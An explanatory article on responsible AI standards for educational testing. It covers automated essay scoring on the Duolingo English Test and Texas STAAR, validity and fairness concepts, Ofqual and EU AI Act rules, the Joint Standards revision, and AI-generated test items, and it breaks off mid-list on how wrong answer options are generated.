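# Responsible AI standards for educational testing: what they require and how they are met

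## How tests use AI and what makes a score trustworthy

Responsible AI standards for educational testing are published principles and practices for organisations that use artificial intelligence to write test questions, score answers or watch for cheating. Testing companies, professional associations and government bodies have issued them. Most of the standards require that scores be valid and reliable, that the test be fair, and that the developer keep test takers' data private and the test secure.

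The standards matter most for high-stakes tests, whose results decide something important, such as admission to a university, graduation from school or a school's public rating. One example is the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), the yearly exams in Texas public schools. Software gives most written answers their first score, and the state uses the results to grade schools and districts from A to F. After people rescored some of the 2026 exams, the ratings of 11 districts and campuses went up (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*).

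### One essay, from question to reported score

Test developers use AI mainly to write questions, estimate how hard they are, score answers, and keep tests secure. The Duolingo English Test uses it for all four. The language-learning company Duolingo sells the test mainly to people applying to universities that teach in English, who take it online in about an hour. Most of what the public knows about how it works comes from the company's own staff. In one task, the Writing Sample, test takers have 30 seconds to prepare and five minutes to write on a single prompt.

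AI's part in that essay starts long before the test taker logs in. *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how language specialists design each type of item, the testing term for a single question or task. Engineers then write instructions for a large language model, a program that has learned to produce language from huge amounts of text. Once the instructions work, the model can quickly produce hundreds or thousands of items. Software filters screen the drafts for biased or violent language, subject experts edit and fact-check them, and two or three more reviewers judge each one for fairness. The resulting stock of items is so large that any two test sessions are unlikely to share even one, so a leaked question is of little use to a cheat.

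Calibration comes next: estimating how hard each item is. It matters most for the vocabulary, reading and listening questions that the test taker answers before the essay, because most of those are adaptive. After each answer the software updates its estimate of the person's ability and picks the next item to match. The usual mathematics is item response theory, which in its simplest form gives the chance of a correct answer as

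P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b the item's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. An error in b therefore turns into an error in the person's score. If the software puts an item's difficulty one unit too low, it expects 73% of evenly matched people to get it right when only half will, and it marks them down for the shortfall.

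Developers normally find an item's difficulty, b, by giving the item to many people. AI can predict b from the item's wording, which could reduce the number of people needed. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, reviewed this research for a non-profit organisation that advises US states on testing. They found the predictions promising, but not accurate enough to replace answers from real students for a live test.

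The test taker now submits the essay, and a program called the Duo Writing Scorer uses measurable stand-ins to grade its content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar. One measure of content is how close the essay is to the prompt when software turns both into lists of numbers that represent meaning. Vocabulary measures include the share of advanced words, and grammar measures include how deeply nested the sentences are. Naismith and colleagues report that the scores correlate with human ratings at 0.85, compared with 0.87 between two human raters. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) says the AI agrees with people "about 85% of the time", which is probably a misreading, since a correlation is not a rate of agreement.

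The essay also goes through a security check before anyone sees a result. In *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality*, Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues (2024), four of them Duolingo employees, describe software that compares each essay with internet text and with essays from past sessions. It highlights any overlap for a proctor, an exam supervisor who in this case reviews the session after it has ended. The proctor has to decide whether the overlap shows a memorised essay or is an innocent stock phrase. Once proctors approve the session, the essay's grade is combined with those from the other writing tasks in a weighted average, which is the writing subscore. The overall score is the average of four subscores on a scale from 10 to 160, so someone with 90 in listening, 100 in speaking, 110 in reading and 120 in writing receives 105.

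### Validity, reliability and fairness

Whether that 105 can be trusted depends first on the construct, the ability or knowledge that the developer wants to measure. For the Writing Sample, the construct is the ability to write in English. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores, so the same 105 could be good evidence that an applicant can follow a lecture in English but no evidence of talent for chemistry. Developers commonly present their evidence as a validity argument, a chain of claims that leads from the test taker's answers to the use of the score.

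Reliability is the consistency of scores across questions, occasions and raters. If one rater gives an essay 2 out of 6 and another gives it 5, the score depends on who read it.

A score can be highly reliable and still invalid for its purpose. Christodoulou and Wheadon, whose company sells AI-assisted judging of school writing, give the example of a ten-word spelling test in *The black box of AI assessment* (2026). Every marker would award the same mark, but the mark would reveal very little about how well the pupil writes. Software makes this failure easy to produce. A program that scored essays by counting words would always give the same essay the same score, without assessing the quality of the writing.

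Real tests also show the gap, though less starkly. Naismith and colleagues compared the scores of people who took the Duolingo test twice within seven days, weighting the sample to resemble all first-time test takers. The two overall scores correlated at 0.96, and the two writing subscores at 0.93. The writing subscore correlates at only 0.54 with the writing score on IELTS, another English exam that universities accept, among people who took both within four months. Duolingo writing scores therefore match each other across retakes far better than they match another measure of what should be much the same ability. The 0.54 does not prove either test wrong, because IELTS scores also contain errors and people's English changes between sittings.

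Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated items and scoring limits how fully its test can represent academic English, which involves long texts and drawing on several sources at once. ETS published her comparison and sells the rival TOEFL exam, so it has an interest in the outcome. Still, her objection is about validity, so a reliability of 0.96 is not evidence against it.

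Validity also suffers when something other than the construct affects scores, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance. For instance, a reading passage about cricket may favor people who know the rules, regardless of their English ability. Duolingo's reviewers check whether passages depend on technical or culture-specific knowledge. They also look for stereotypes and descriptions of violence, which can upset or distract some readers.

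A test is unfair when such a barrier mainly affects one group. Fairness means that people of equal ability have an equal chance to show it, whatever their sex, first language or disability. Checking for fairness means comparing equally able members of each group, because a difference between the groups' averages may reflect a real difference in what they have learned.

Privacy and security are separate requirements because a test can satisfy everything above and still fail on them. If a state sent every pupil's essay to a public chatbot that scored pupils of all backgrounds with equal accuracy, the scoring would be fair but would breach pupils' privacy, since public chatbots, as Lorié and Dadey point out, typically do not guarantee the security of what users submit. It could also compromise the test's security, because an answer can reveal the question. Security measures can also make a test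 unfair. Research that Lorié and Dadey cite found that automated proctoring can penalise students for their skin tone, the way they move or the room behind them. Burstein and colleagues admit that their own plagiarism detectors might introduce bias, and they suggest considering fairness under every standard.

### Trained engines and prompted language models

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) traces automated scoring to a 1966 system called Project Essay Grader. Later scoring engines learn from essays people have already scored. Experts first pick sample answers that typify each score, and raters use these to score a large batch. Software then works out which measurable properties of the answers best predict the raters' scores. After checks against further human ratings, the engine scores new answers to the same question.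 A typical engine needs new training before it can score answers to a different question.

A developer can instead prompt a general-purpose language model to score essays, giving it the scoring guide and perhaps a few scored examples. This removes the need for thousands of rated essays, though the developer still needs some to check the results. It also gives the developer less control over how the model weighs the criteria. Bulut and colleagues describe a small trial in which one human rater and two versions of ChatGPT scored 30 essays in Mandarin from 0 to 6. The models were given the official scoring guide and ten examples. On the essay that the paper examines closely, the human put most weight on whether the writer had completed the task, while the models scored each criterion separately and took the average. Both models are now old, but a newer one could also follow a guide exactly and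 still weigh its parts differently from the raters.

The two approaches differ in whether the developer trained the system on human ratings of answers to the question being scored or asked a general model to score the answers. Both can use a language model, so the presence of one is a poor way to tell them apart. Duolingo trained its Duo Writing Scorer on thousands of human-scored answers, and one of the scorer's measures of coherence comes from a language model that the company adjusted using expert ratings. Cambium Assessment, a testing contractor, has used language models in its engines since 2020 to sort answers into score categories, not to generate text. Lorié and Dadey cite a Texas Education Agency document for this. According to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), Texas officials stress that their engine differs from generative AI such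 as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. A chatbot's underlying model does not normally change between essays either, so this is a weak distinction.

Today the large high-stakes programmes mostly use trained engines, and they differ in how much they leave to people:

- In Texas the engine scores written answers first, and at least 25% then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. An agency representative told the Hays Free Press that the engine measures features of writing quality, such as syntax, spelling and paragraphing, along with features of meaning.
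- Duolingo's AI scores every answer, and people check sessions for cheating.
- In England the exams regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark, a rule restated in Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*.

Prompted models are more common in lower-stakes assessment. The Austin Chronicle reported in May 2026 on an English teacher who thought she had used AI to score one set of practice essays, so that her students could see the kind of feedback their future "evaluator" might give. Universities are exploring the same tools to reduce their markers' workload. However, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported researchers' conclusion that language models cannot be relied on to assess student performance accurately.

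### New questions for an old practice

Test developers have decades of experience with careless raters, leaked papers and badly worded questions, but AI changes the problem in four ways. First, a flaw in a scoring engine can affect every essay it reads, while a harsh human rater affects one pile. Engines are attractive because they save money and labor. Texas estimates that scoring its essays by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Second, scores become harder to explain. When three American professional associations last revised their joint testing standards, in 2014, the worry was how engines defined their features and combined them into a score. A language model has far too many internal settings for anyone to work out from them why it gave a particular score. Third, language models invent things, and a reviewer who does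 not know the subject well may miss a false but fluent statement in a question. Fourth, models change. A score of 105 should mean the same in March as in May, but a developer that rents a model from an outside company does not control when that company alters it. Even an unchanged model may give one essay two different scores unless the developer switches off the randomness in its output. For live scoring, Lorié and Dadey therefore want a fixed system that the testing agency controls and that always gives the same answer the same score.

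## Which standards apply and what they require

Documents on AI in testing fall into four groups: law and regulation, professional standards, guidelines, and standards that testing companies write for themselves. It helps to know how binding each document is before comparing what they require. For example, exam boards in England must obey Ofqual's ban on leaving a student's mark to AI alone, but test developers are free to ignore Lorié and Dadey's advice to use a fixed scoring system.

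### Sorting the documents by force

The most far-reaching law is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which regulates AI that scores tests, decides admissions or watches for cheating. In England, Ofqual enforces the General Conditions of Recognition, the rules for exam boards and other organisations that award regulated qualifications. Privacy law also applies.

The leading professional standards are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, or Joint Standards. Three American associations write them together: the American Educational Research Association (AERA) for education researchers, the American Psychological Association (APA) for psychologists, and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) for testing specialists. No regulator enforces the Joint Standards directly, but a US federal law, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, requires the yearly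 tests that states give in their schools, such as the Texas STAAR exams, to be consistent with nationally recognised professional and technical testing standards.

Guidelines are not binding in themselves. The International Test Commission (ITC), which promotes good testing practice across countries, and the Association of Test Publishers (ATP), the industry's trade body, wrote joint guidelines for technology-based assessment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for all kinds of organisations. The Center for Assessment, which published Lorié and Dadey's review, writes guidance for US states. The Stanford Accelerator for Learning announced a white paper on responsible student assessment, produced with the testing organisation ETS, in *Measuring what matters* (2026).

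States can make advice on AI binding by writing it into their contracts with testing companies. Rupp (2026) wrote a guide for the Center for Assessment with sample wording for these contracts. Members of Maryland's technical advisory committee criticised a draft in December 2025, and Rupp acknowledges drafting some of the wording with an AI tool. Such a clause may matter more to a company working for a state than any published set of principles, because the state can enforce it.

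Standards that a company writes for itself are the weakest. *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025) includes a disclaimer that it is not legally binding and that Duolingo's internal processes may differ from it at any given time. *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025) presents five AI principles as ETS's own, but it belongs to a research series whose standard notice attributes the views to the authors and not necessarily to ETS's officers and trustees.

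| Document | Issuer | Date | Force | Main demands on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Union | 2024; high-risk duties apply from December 2027 | Law | Risk management, sound data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy for scoring, admissions and proctoring systems |
| Rules on AI marking and invigilation | Ofqual | 2023; policy paper 2024 | Regulation, England | No AI as sole marker; AI as sole remote invigilator unlikely to comply |
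| Joint Standards | AERA, APA and NCME | 2014; under revision | Professional standard, with weight in US federal law | Evidence for every intended use of a score; documented grounds for any scoring algorithm |
| Guidelines for technology-based assessment | ITC and ATP | 2022 | Guideline | Valid, reliable and fair testing in digital settings |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 2023 | Voluntary, all sectors | Identify, measure and manage the risks of an AI system |
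| Guidance for US states | Lorié and Dadey; Rupp | 2026 | Advice; binding if a contract includes it | Safeguards for each use of AI; contract terms |
| Responsible AI Standards | Duolingo | 2023; third version 2025 | Company standard, expressly not binding | Four standards and 13 goals, mostly duties to specify, evaluate and document |
| Principles for responsible AI | ETS | 2025 | Company principles | Representative data, bias analysis, privacy, explanation and continuing review |

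### Binding rules in England and the EU

Ofqual's rule on AI marking dates from September 2023, earlier than many accounts suggest. A letter that month told all awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work does not comply with the regulations (Ofqual, 2024). Ofqual reasoned that its regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, which AI alone cannot supply. It also chose to be cautious because bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency in AI marking could make the system unfair. About 240 awarding organisations issue some 11 million certificates a year in England, and Ofqual put stability ahead of untested technology in the highest-stakes processes.

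Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker, but it sees opportunities for AI to complement human marking and check its quality, for instance by flagging a script whose mark looks out of line. Its January 2026 working paper, published to encourage discussion of ways to combine AI with human markers, did not change that rule. Ofqual's position on remote invigilation (proctoring) is a little softer. In December 2023 it told awarding organisations that using AI as the only invigilator was "unlikely to be compliant", and it promised to review that view as evidence came in. Ofqual has reserved the right to add, remove or amend rules, so an exam board should check for newer guidance before it designs a marking process.

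What the rule covers depends partly on the definition of AI. Ofqual follows a UK government definition under which AI is "adaptive" and "autonomous", meaning it can go beyond the purpose it was designed for and make decisions without a person. Ofqual's example of a system that is not AI is computer-based marking in which human experts set the marking scheme and the software cannot depart from it. That clearly exempts a multiple-choice scanner. A trained essay engine is harder to place, because no expert wrote its scoring rules, yet it does not change once training ends. The OECD definition that Johnson uses plainly includes a trained engine. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it allows adaptiveness to vary between systems. Burstein also includes "AI-adjacent" statistical methods. A developer that wants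 one policy for several countries is safest treating every trained engine as AI.

The EU's AI Act sorts AI by its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses that are high-risk, meaning that the developer may sell the system only if it meets a set of requirements. Four of them are in education:

- deciding who gains admission to a school, college or university, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating what people have learned, including when the result steers their further learning;
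- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or be able to enter;
- monitoring students for prohibited conduct during tests.

The list therefore includes essay scoring and AI proctoring but not drafting questions. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work or check decisions people have already made, provided the system does not profile individuals. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, give the example of software that checks grades a teacher has already given and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern.

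Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, train it on relevant and representative data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and give customers clear instructions. The system must also be accurate and secure. The Act's article on human oversight requires overseers to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, and be able to override its output or stop it. Unlike Ofqual, the EU does not require a person to judge each essay, so AI could score every answer if trained staff could step in. Developers of education systems carry out the Act's conformity check themselves, without an outside inspector.

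These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Since February 2025, the EU has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions in schools and universities, except for medical or safety reasons, so a proctoring company cannot sell an EU university software for detecting guilt or anxiety in students' faces.

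Suppose a company wants to use one essay engine in England, Ireland and Texas. If the test in England is a regulated qualification, its marking must involve human judgement. In Ireland the engine could score alone, but from December 2027 the company would have to meet the Act's high-risk duties. This would apply even if the company were based in the United States, because the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU. In Texas the state's contract would set most of the terms, with the Joint Standards as background. The rule in England would be the most expensive to meet, because the company would still have to pay markers.

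### The Joint Standards and their revision

The three associations have published the Joint Standards since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The current edition, from 2014, replaced the 1999 edition and has been free to read since March 2021.

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* begins by requiring developers to state each intended interpretation and use of a score and to provide evidence for it. Further chapters cover reliability, fairness, test development, administration, scoring and the rights of test takers. Few passages deal with AI, and Standard 4.19 is the most direct. It requires a developer that uses an algorithm to score complex answers to document what answers look like at each score level, and the theory and data that justify the algorithm. Burstein argues that automated essay scoring is the only AI topic the 2014 edition addresses. The book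 has no provisions on software that writes questions, training data that leaves out some groups, or language models that invent facts.

*Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents wanted the next edition to address AI, machine learning and automation, and to set standards for technology-based testing. On 12 June 2024, the associations named the committee that would write that edition (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). Committee members have since presented proposed changes at joint AERA and NCME sessions, including changes to the chapters on developing, administering and scoring tests.

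In June 2026 the revision was still "on track for public comment in early fall", according to NCME's *President's Message* (2026). As of early December 2026 there is no clear sign of a public draft, so what the new edition will require of AI remains open. Developers should check whether a draft has appeared before relying on the 2014 text for a test that will run for years. A public comment period would also be their best chance to influence the wording.

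NCME has meanwhile started separate work on AI. The June message introduced a Presidential Task Force on Validity, Fairness, and Quality in AI-Integrated Assessment. By August the group had formed under the shorter name Task Force on Responsible AI (NCME, *President's Message*, 2026). Its plans include a survey of members' priorities, webinars, training, conference sessions, and practical guidance in the form of briefs, checklists and worked examples. Kadriye Ercikan, the NCME president who set up the task force, works at ETS, whose tests any such guidance would affect. A checklist from the task force could be useful sooner than a new edition of the Joint Standards, but it would lack the standing that federal law gives the Standards.

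### The Duolingo standards in full

Duolingo published the first version of its standards in April 2023, and Burstein describes them as the first for any assessment programme. The third version, from August 2025, updates the references and makes editorial changes.

Duolingo's research team drew up its responsible AI standards in five steps. It first reviewed the literature on ethical principles for AI. It then compared general frameworks, including NIST's, with documents specific to testing, including the Joint Standards and the ITC and ATP guidelines. Next it consulted Duolingo's own specialists in linguistics, language assessment, statistics, machine learning, security and law, along with one outside expert in responsible AI. The team settled on four principles and worked with the outside expert to write a rationale, goals and detailed sub-goals for each. Finally, it published the standards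 and invited public comments. Burstein credits Pascale Fung, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, with a key role in shaping the original version. The description of the consultation does not include test takers or the universities that rely on the scores, so they would have to contribute through the public comment address.

Each of the four principles became a standard, and the standards contain 13 goals between them.

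**Validity and reliability**

- *Goal 1.1: specify the processes for building a validity argument.* The developer describes the English ability that the test targets and checks that items match it. Human experts help to evaluate how accurate and fair the scoring engine is. Scoring methods have to be explainable, and each feature the engine measures needs a clear link to the construct. The developer also studies how reliable AI-written items are and how test scores relate to outside measures, such as other tests.
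- *Goal 1.2: evaluate the AI that creates items, calibrates them and scores answers.* People review the quality of generated items and help to confirm that the software predicts difficulty and scores answers accurately. If an evaluation gives a poor result, the developer changes the system and evaluates it again.

**Fairness**

- *Goal 2.1: specify how AI supports access, accessibility, accommodations, inclusion and appeals.* This covers the price of the test, the devices it needs and the time it takes. The interface must comply with accessibility standards, and AI must not interfere with accommodations for test takers with, for example, low vision. Reviewers apply principles that remove barriers unrelated to English ability. Test takers can appeal when the company suspects them of cheating.
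- *Goal 2.2: specify who is represented in the data and among the experts, and where bias may arise.* The developer evaluates how well the data behind the AI represent the people who take the test. If few of the rated essays come from speakers of a particular language, for instance, the engine may score that group wrongly. The developer also documents known bias in algorithms, in generated items and in human ratings.

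**Privacy and security**

- *Goal 3.1: specify methods for protecting data from collection onwards.* The developer records where data came from, how it obtained them, whether test takers consented, and what it changed. Its handling must comply with the company's privacy policy and with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The records cover identity documents, biometric data, typing patterns, answers and scores.
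- *Goal 3.2: specify how to protect test takers and items during the test.* The developer verifies each person's identity, secures the identity data, publishes the rules and makes outside help hard to reach, for example by delivering the test through a desktop application.
- *Goal 3.3: specify fair and reliable proctoring, item development and statistical checks.* People and AI work together to identify cheating. The developer documents the algorithm, how it trains proctors to use it, and how they report suspected bias. It also keeps the stock of items large and fresh, tracks how often people see each one, guards against theft and looks for unusual changes in people's scores.

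**Accountability and transparency**

- *Goal 4.1: assess how AI affects test takers and the institutions that use scores.* The developer documents where it uses AI, including in practice materials, and any unintended risks. It also records outside changes that may call for a different system, such as new admission requirements or a shift in who takes the test.
- *Goal 4.2: document the AI behind the validity argument, item creation, calibration and scoring.* The record gives the reason for each method and explains how each scoring feature relates to the skill it stands for.
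- *Goal 4.3: document how people work with the AI.* This means recording which tasks people must do themselves and which they supervise, such as checking generated text for invented facts. The developer estimates whether it can sustain the human work in time and money. It also records reviewers' qualifications and demographic make-up, the tools and scoring guides that support them, and the risk of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output.
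- *Goal 4.4: document the qualifications required of human experts.* The criteria have to be specific to each activity, and the developer may use them in job descriptions.
- *Goal 4.5: share research about the use of AI.* The developer gives priority to peer-reviewed, open-access publication, and adds white papers and plain-language articles.
- *Goal 4.6: publish how the test uses AI and test takers' data.* The explanation appears on the test's website, in terms that test takers and universities can understand.

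Most of these goals call for a description, a study or a record, and none of the 58 sub-points sets a numerical threshold. Goal 1.1, for example, has the developer compare its engine with human raters but sets no minimum level of agreement. Two companies could both follow the standards even if one's engine were much less accurate, although anyone who read their published research could see the difference.

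The standards treat bias similarly. Burstein justifies the fairness standard as necessary to avoid algorithms "known to contain or generate bias", while goal 2.2 requires the developer to evaluate and document such bias. The clearest duty to fix an AI system after a bad result is in the last sub-point of goal 1.2, on "suboptimal evaluation outcomes", but the standards do not define "suboptimal". The right to appeal is also narrow. It covers people whom the company suspects of cheating, and the standards do not mention test takers who think the AI scored an essay wrongly.

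### How NIST, ETS and the testing guidelines compare

Duolingo's team reviewed NIST's framework among other general documents, but Burstein does not match it point by point with Duolingo's standards. The comparison is fairly easy because the framework is based on seven qualities of trustworthy AI. The ETS principles can be matched to the same qualities.

| Quality in the NIST framework | Duolingo standards | ETS principles |
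|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Goals 1.1 and 1.2 | Educational impact and integrity |
| Safe | No separate goal | No separate principle |
| Secure and resilient | Goals 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | Privacy and security |
| Accountable and transparent | Goals 4.1 to 4.6 | Transparency, explainability and accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | Goals 1.1 and 4.2 | Transparency, explainability and accountability |
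| Privacy-enhanced | Goals 3.1, 3.2 and 4.6 | Privacy and security |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Goals 2.1 and 2.2; bias in proctoring under 3.3 | Fairness and bias mitigation |

The empty row is reasonable because NIST defines safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment, and an essay engine poses less of that risk than a self-driving car. The framework also divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Duolingo's goals cover governing and measuring well, but they cover much less of managing, which includes deciding what to do about the risks a developer finds.

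ETS's fifth principle, continuous improvement, applies to all seven qualities. Johnson wants developers to keep evaluating and refining their systems as learners and schools change. He is firmer than Duolingo about bias, telling developers to "detect and rectify" it, and more specific about data. A developer should first define the population that the system will serve by age, schooling, language, income, location and other relevant traits. It should then clearly define the system's output, the human decision that the system tries to reproduce, and the groups for which it wants to ensure fairness. If the data still come mostly from suburban middle-class students, the developer should weight the sample to resemble the real population. Otherwise the system may work less well for pupils in poor urban schools or rural areas, and the fairness check may not reveal the problem.

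Johnson also recommends updating the data regularly so that a system keeps up with new slang or a changed curriculum. This seems to conflict with Lorié and Dadey's call for a fixed system in live scoring. A developer can do both by collecting new data all year but replacing the engine only between test seasons, after checking that the old and new versions give comparable scores. A test like Duolingo's, which people can take on any day, has no break between seasons, so the developer has to create one.

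Duolingo's standards are more useful than ETS's as a list of records to keep. ETS's standards cover a wider field, including teaching tools and AI's environmental effects, and much of their text describes aspirations for learners that nobody could audit.

The ITC and ATP guidelines differ from both because they cover technology in general, with AI alongside online delivery, digital reporting and data management. They also had a wider range of contributors. The Association of Test Publishers' *New Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment Open for Public Commentary Until May 15* describes dozens of invited authors and ten advisory groups representing different regions and areas of practice, while Duolingo's team had one outside expert. But the guidelines were finished in 2022, when few developers were using large language models to write or score tests, so a developer who does either will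 find more specific help in the company documents. Duolingo's team drew on the guidelines for its own fairness standard, particularly on access and accommodations.

### Does AI need its own standards?

Some in the field hold that the Joint Standards are enough. On this view, developers must provide the same evidence of validity whether a person or a program produced the score, and a scoring engine that marks down speakers of one dialect breaches the fairness requirements just as a biased rater would. Johnson writes that ETS's principles are "not unique to AI" and reflect values that have guided measurement for decades. Melconian (2026) writes in *AI and the Future of Testing Standards* that AI does not replace the Joint Standards but "raises the evidence burden". Melconian runs Globebyte, an assessment technology company, and wrote for readers who run professional certification exams.

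General principles also last longer than detailed rules. The Joint Standards went fifteen years between their 1999 and 2014 editions, while Duolingo reached the third version of its standards in a little over two. Detailed rules about today's language models might be out of date before a committee of three associations could approve them. A single set of standards also prevents developers from closely examining every error a scoring engine makes while ignoring those of the human raters it replaced.

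The first argument for separate standards is that the existing ones are old. Burstein points out that the classic frameworks for validity and fairness date from the time of paper tests and the first computer-based ones, and do not directly address the use of technology. A careful reader could work out from the 2014 edition that a generated reading passage needs a fact check, since an invented fact could confuse a test taker who knows better, and that people who check AI scores need a warning against trusting them too much. But nothing in the edition prompts a developer to think of either, and a company under pressure to launch is unlikely to work out duties that no one has written down. NCME's president thinks the problem goes beyond missing detail. In a keynote that Ercikan summarised in the July edition of NCME's *President's Message* (2026), she called for a paradigm shift in measurement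 and for expanding concepts such as validity and fairness.

The disagreement is partly about the word "standards". Johnson believes that the principles are old, yet gives pages of advice on training data that is not in the 2014 book. Someone would also have to write down what evidence Melconian's greater burden requires. The more important question is whether AI creates any duty that the old principles could not support, and it is hard to find one in Duolingo's list. Its most novel requirements, such as documenting who labelled the training data or telling reviewers about automation bias, all serve validity or fairness. NCME members have tried applying the old principles to AI. One event in NCME's *Aligning AI with Assessment Standards* (2026) offered a case study of AI-generated reading passages for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main US national survey of what pupils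 know. Its central question was whether AI could meet standards.

Defenders of the Joint Standards seem right about the principles, but critics are right that the 2014 edition has too little detail to work from. The committee could address both concerns by putting specific AI requirements in the revision. States would then have them in a document that already carries weight under federal law, and companies could not choose which ones to adopt. Leaving the detail to companies would be worse because each decides what its standards omit, as Duolingo did with appeals against a score. Until a new edition appears, a developer can combine the principles in the Joint Standards with Duolingo's list of AI records, ETS's advice on training data, and whatever the law requires where its test takers live.

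## Defining the test and producing questions with AI

A developer that follows the Joint Standards or Duolingo's goal 1.1 needs a validity argument. Drafting the argument before writing any questions is best, because it shows which claims each use of AI puts at risk.

### The validity argument

A university that admits someone because of an English score relies on several assumptions, which testing specialists call inferences. Michael Kane, who developed the argument-based approach to validity, identified at least three: the scoring was appropriate and unbiased, the person would get a similar score on another version of the test, and performance on the test carries over to the real setting. In 2008 Carol Chapelle and colleagues applied Kane's approach to the TOEFL and added three more. Burstein and LaFlair (2025), who both work at Duolingo, use all six in *Where Assessment Validation and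 Responsible AI Meet* to sort the evidence for tests that rely on AI.

| Inference | What a score user assumes | Evidence it needs | How AI could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain definition | The tasks call on abilities that the real setting requires | Specialists' analysis of the setting and of each task | A language model writes only the kinds of text that it writes well |
| Evaluation | The scoring is accurate and unbiased | Scoring guides, rater training, agreement between engine and raters | A scoring engine marks one group too low |
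| Generalization | The person would score much the same on another version | Reliability studies, comparisons between versions | Wrong predictions of difficulty make scores from two versions incomparable |
| Explanation | The score reflects the construct and not something else | Item review, bias statistics, studies of how people reach their answers | An invented fact in a passage confuses well-informed readers |
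| Extrapolation | Performance on the test matches performance outside it | Correlations with other tests and with later grades | Tasks that suit automation have little in common with university work |
| Utilization | The score is meaningful and useful for the decision | Clear information for score users, studies of the consequences | A chatbot writes the answers and the applicant gets the credit |

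Good evidence for one inference cannot make up for a gap in another. For example, Ellis Page, who developed the 1966 scoring system Project Essay Grader, measured how well its scores agreed with those of human judges, which is evidence for the evaluation inference. But the system relied on essay length, using the fourth root of the word count. Longer essays are often better, so the scores could agree with the judges' while measuring something else, and the explanation inference had no support.

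Researchers have not settled where each AI practice belongs in the argument. Burstein and colleagues put proctoring for plagiarism under evaluation, while Burstein and LaFlair, who both worked on that earlier paper, put proctoring under utilization. The placement matters little as long as the evidence appears somewhere. Some effects of AI, such as the carbon emissions from running large models, fall outside the chain. Burstein and LaFlair call these indirect harms and want developers to monitor them separately.

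### From construct to task

Burstein and colleagues describe six steps for developing a task, using Duolingo's Interactive Reading as an example. Each test includes two of these tasks, which last seven or eight minutes each. The test taker reads a passage and answers five kinds of question: picking missing words, picking a sentence that completes the text, highlighting the part that answers a comprehension question, picking the main idea and picking a title.

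Specialists first define the construct, in this case academic reading, which they divide into two parts. Reading for orientation means searching a text for specific information and quickly getting its general idea. Reading for information and argument means understanding the main ideas, connecting them with each other and with what the reader already knows, and combining information from several texts or from different parts of a long one.

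The second step is to specify the task and its scoring. Passages are either expository, like textbooks and news articles, or narrative, like the biographies and ethnographic reports that students also read. The highlighting and missing-word tasks cover reading for orientation. The sentence, main idea and title questions cover reading for information and argument.

The definition includes combining several texts, but each of the five kinds of question is about a single passage. This gap is part of Cushing's objection that automation limits how fully the test represents academic English. Reviewing individual items will not fix it, because the test would still leave out part of its construct even if every passage were excellent. Test developers can find such gaps in the specification by listing each part of the definition next to the question that tests it.

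Duolingo tries out new task designs on volunteers taking its free practice test. According to Naismith and colleagues, the company assigns versions of a task at random, then adjusts details such as the instructions, the time limit and the number of wrong options. Some volunteers also think aloud while software records their voice and screen, and researchers compare what they said with their answers. These recordings are evidence for explanation because researchers could probably tell from them if people were able to pick the right title by matching words without reading the passage.

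### Prompts, passages and wrong answers

In the third step, machine learning specialists and assessment specialists work together to write the prompts for the language model. Burstein and LaFlair suggest treating the prompt as an item specification, the document that tells human writers what a question should contain. For a reading passage, the prompt can specify the type of text, length, subject, vocabulary difficulty and target level on the Common European Framework of Reference, a six-level scale of language ability. Reviewers can then check each passage against the prompt that produced it.

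In the fourth step, the model (GPT-4 in the published account) generates passages and questions in bulk. The prompt can include sample passages to imitate and a list of topics, such as science subjects.

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question, which testers call distractors, are harder to produce than the right one. A distractor that is clearly wrong gives the answer away, and one that is too good may be correct as well. Duolingo uses different methods for different questions:

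- For main ideas and titles, the model writes alternative texts, and their main ideas and titles become the wrong options. If the passage explains how bees find flowers, for instance, one option might come from a text about how ants find food. Software then selects among the candidates using their similarity in meaning and the probability that the language model assigns to them.
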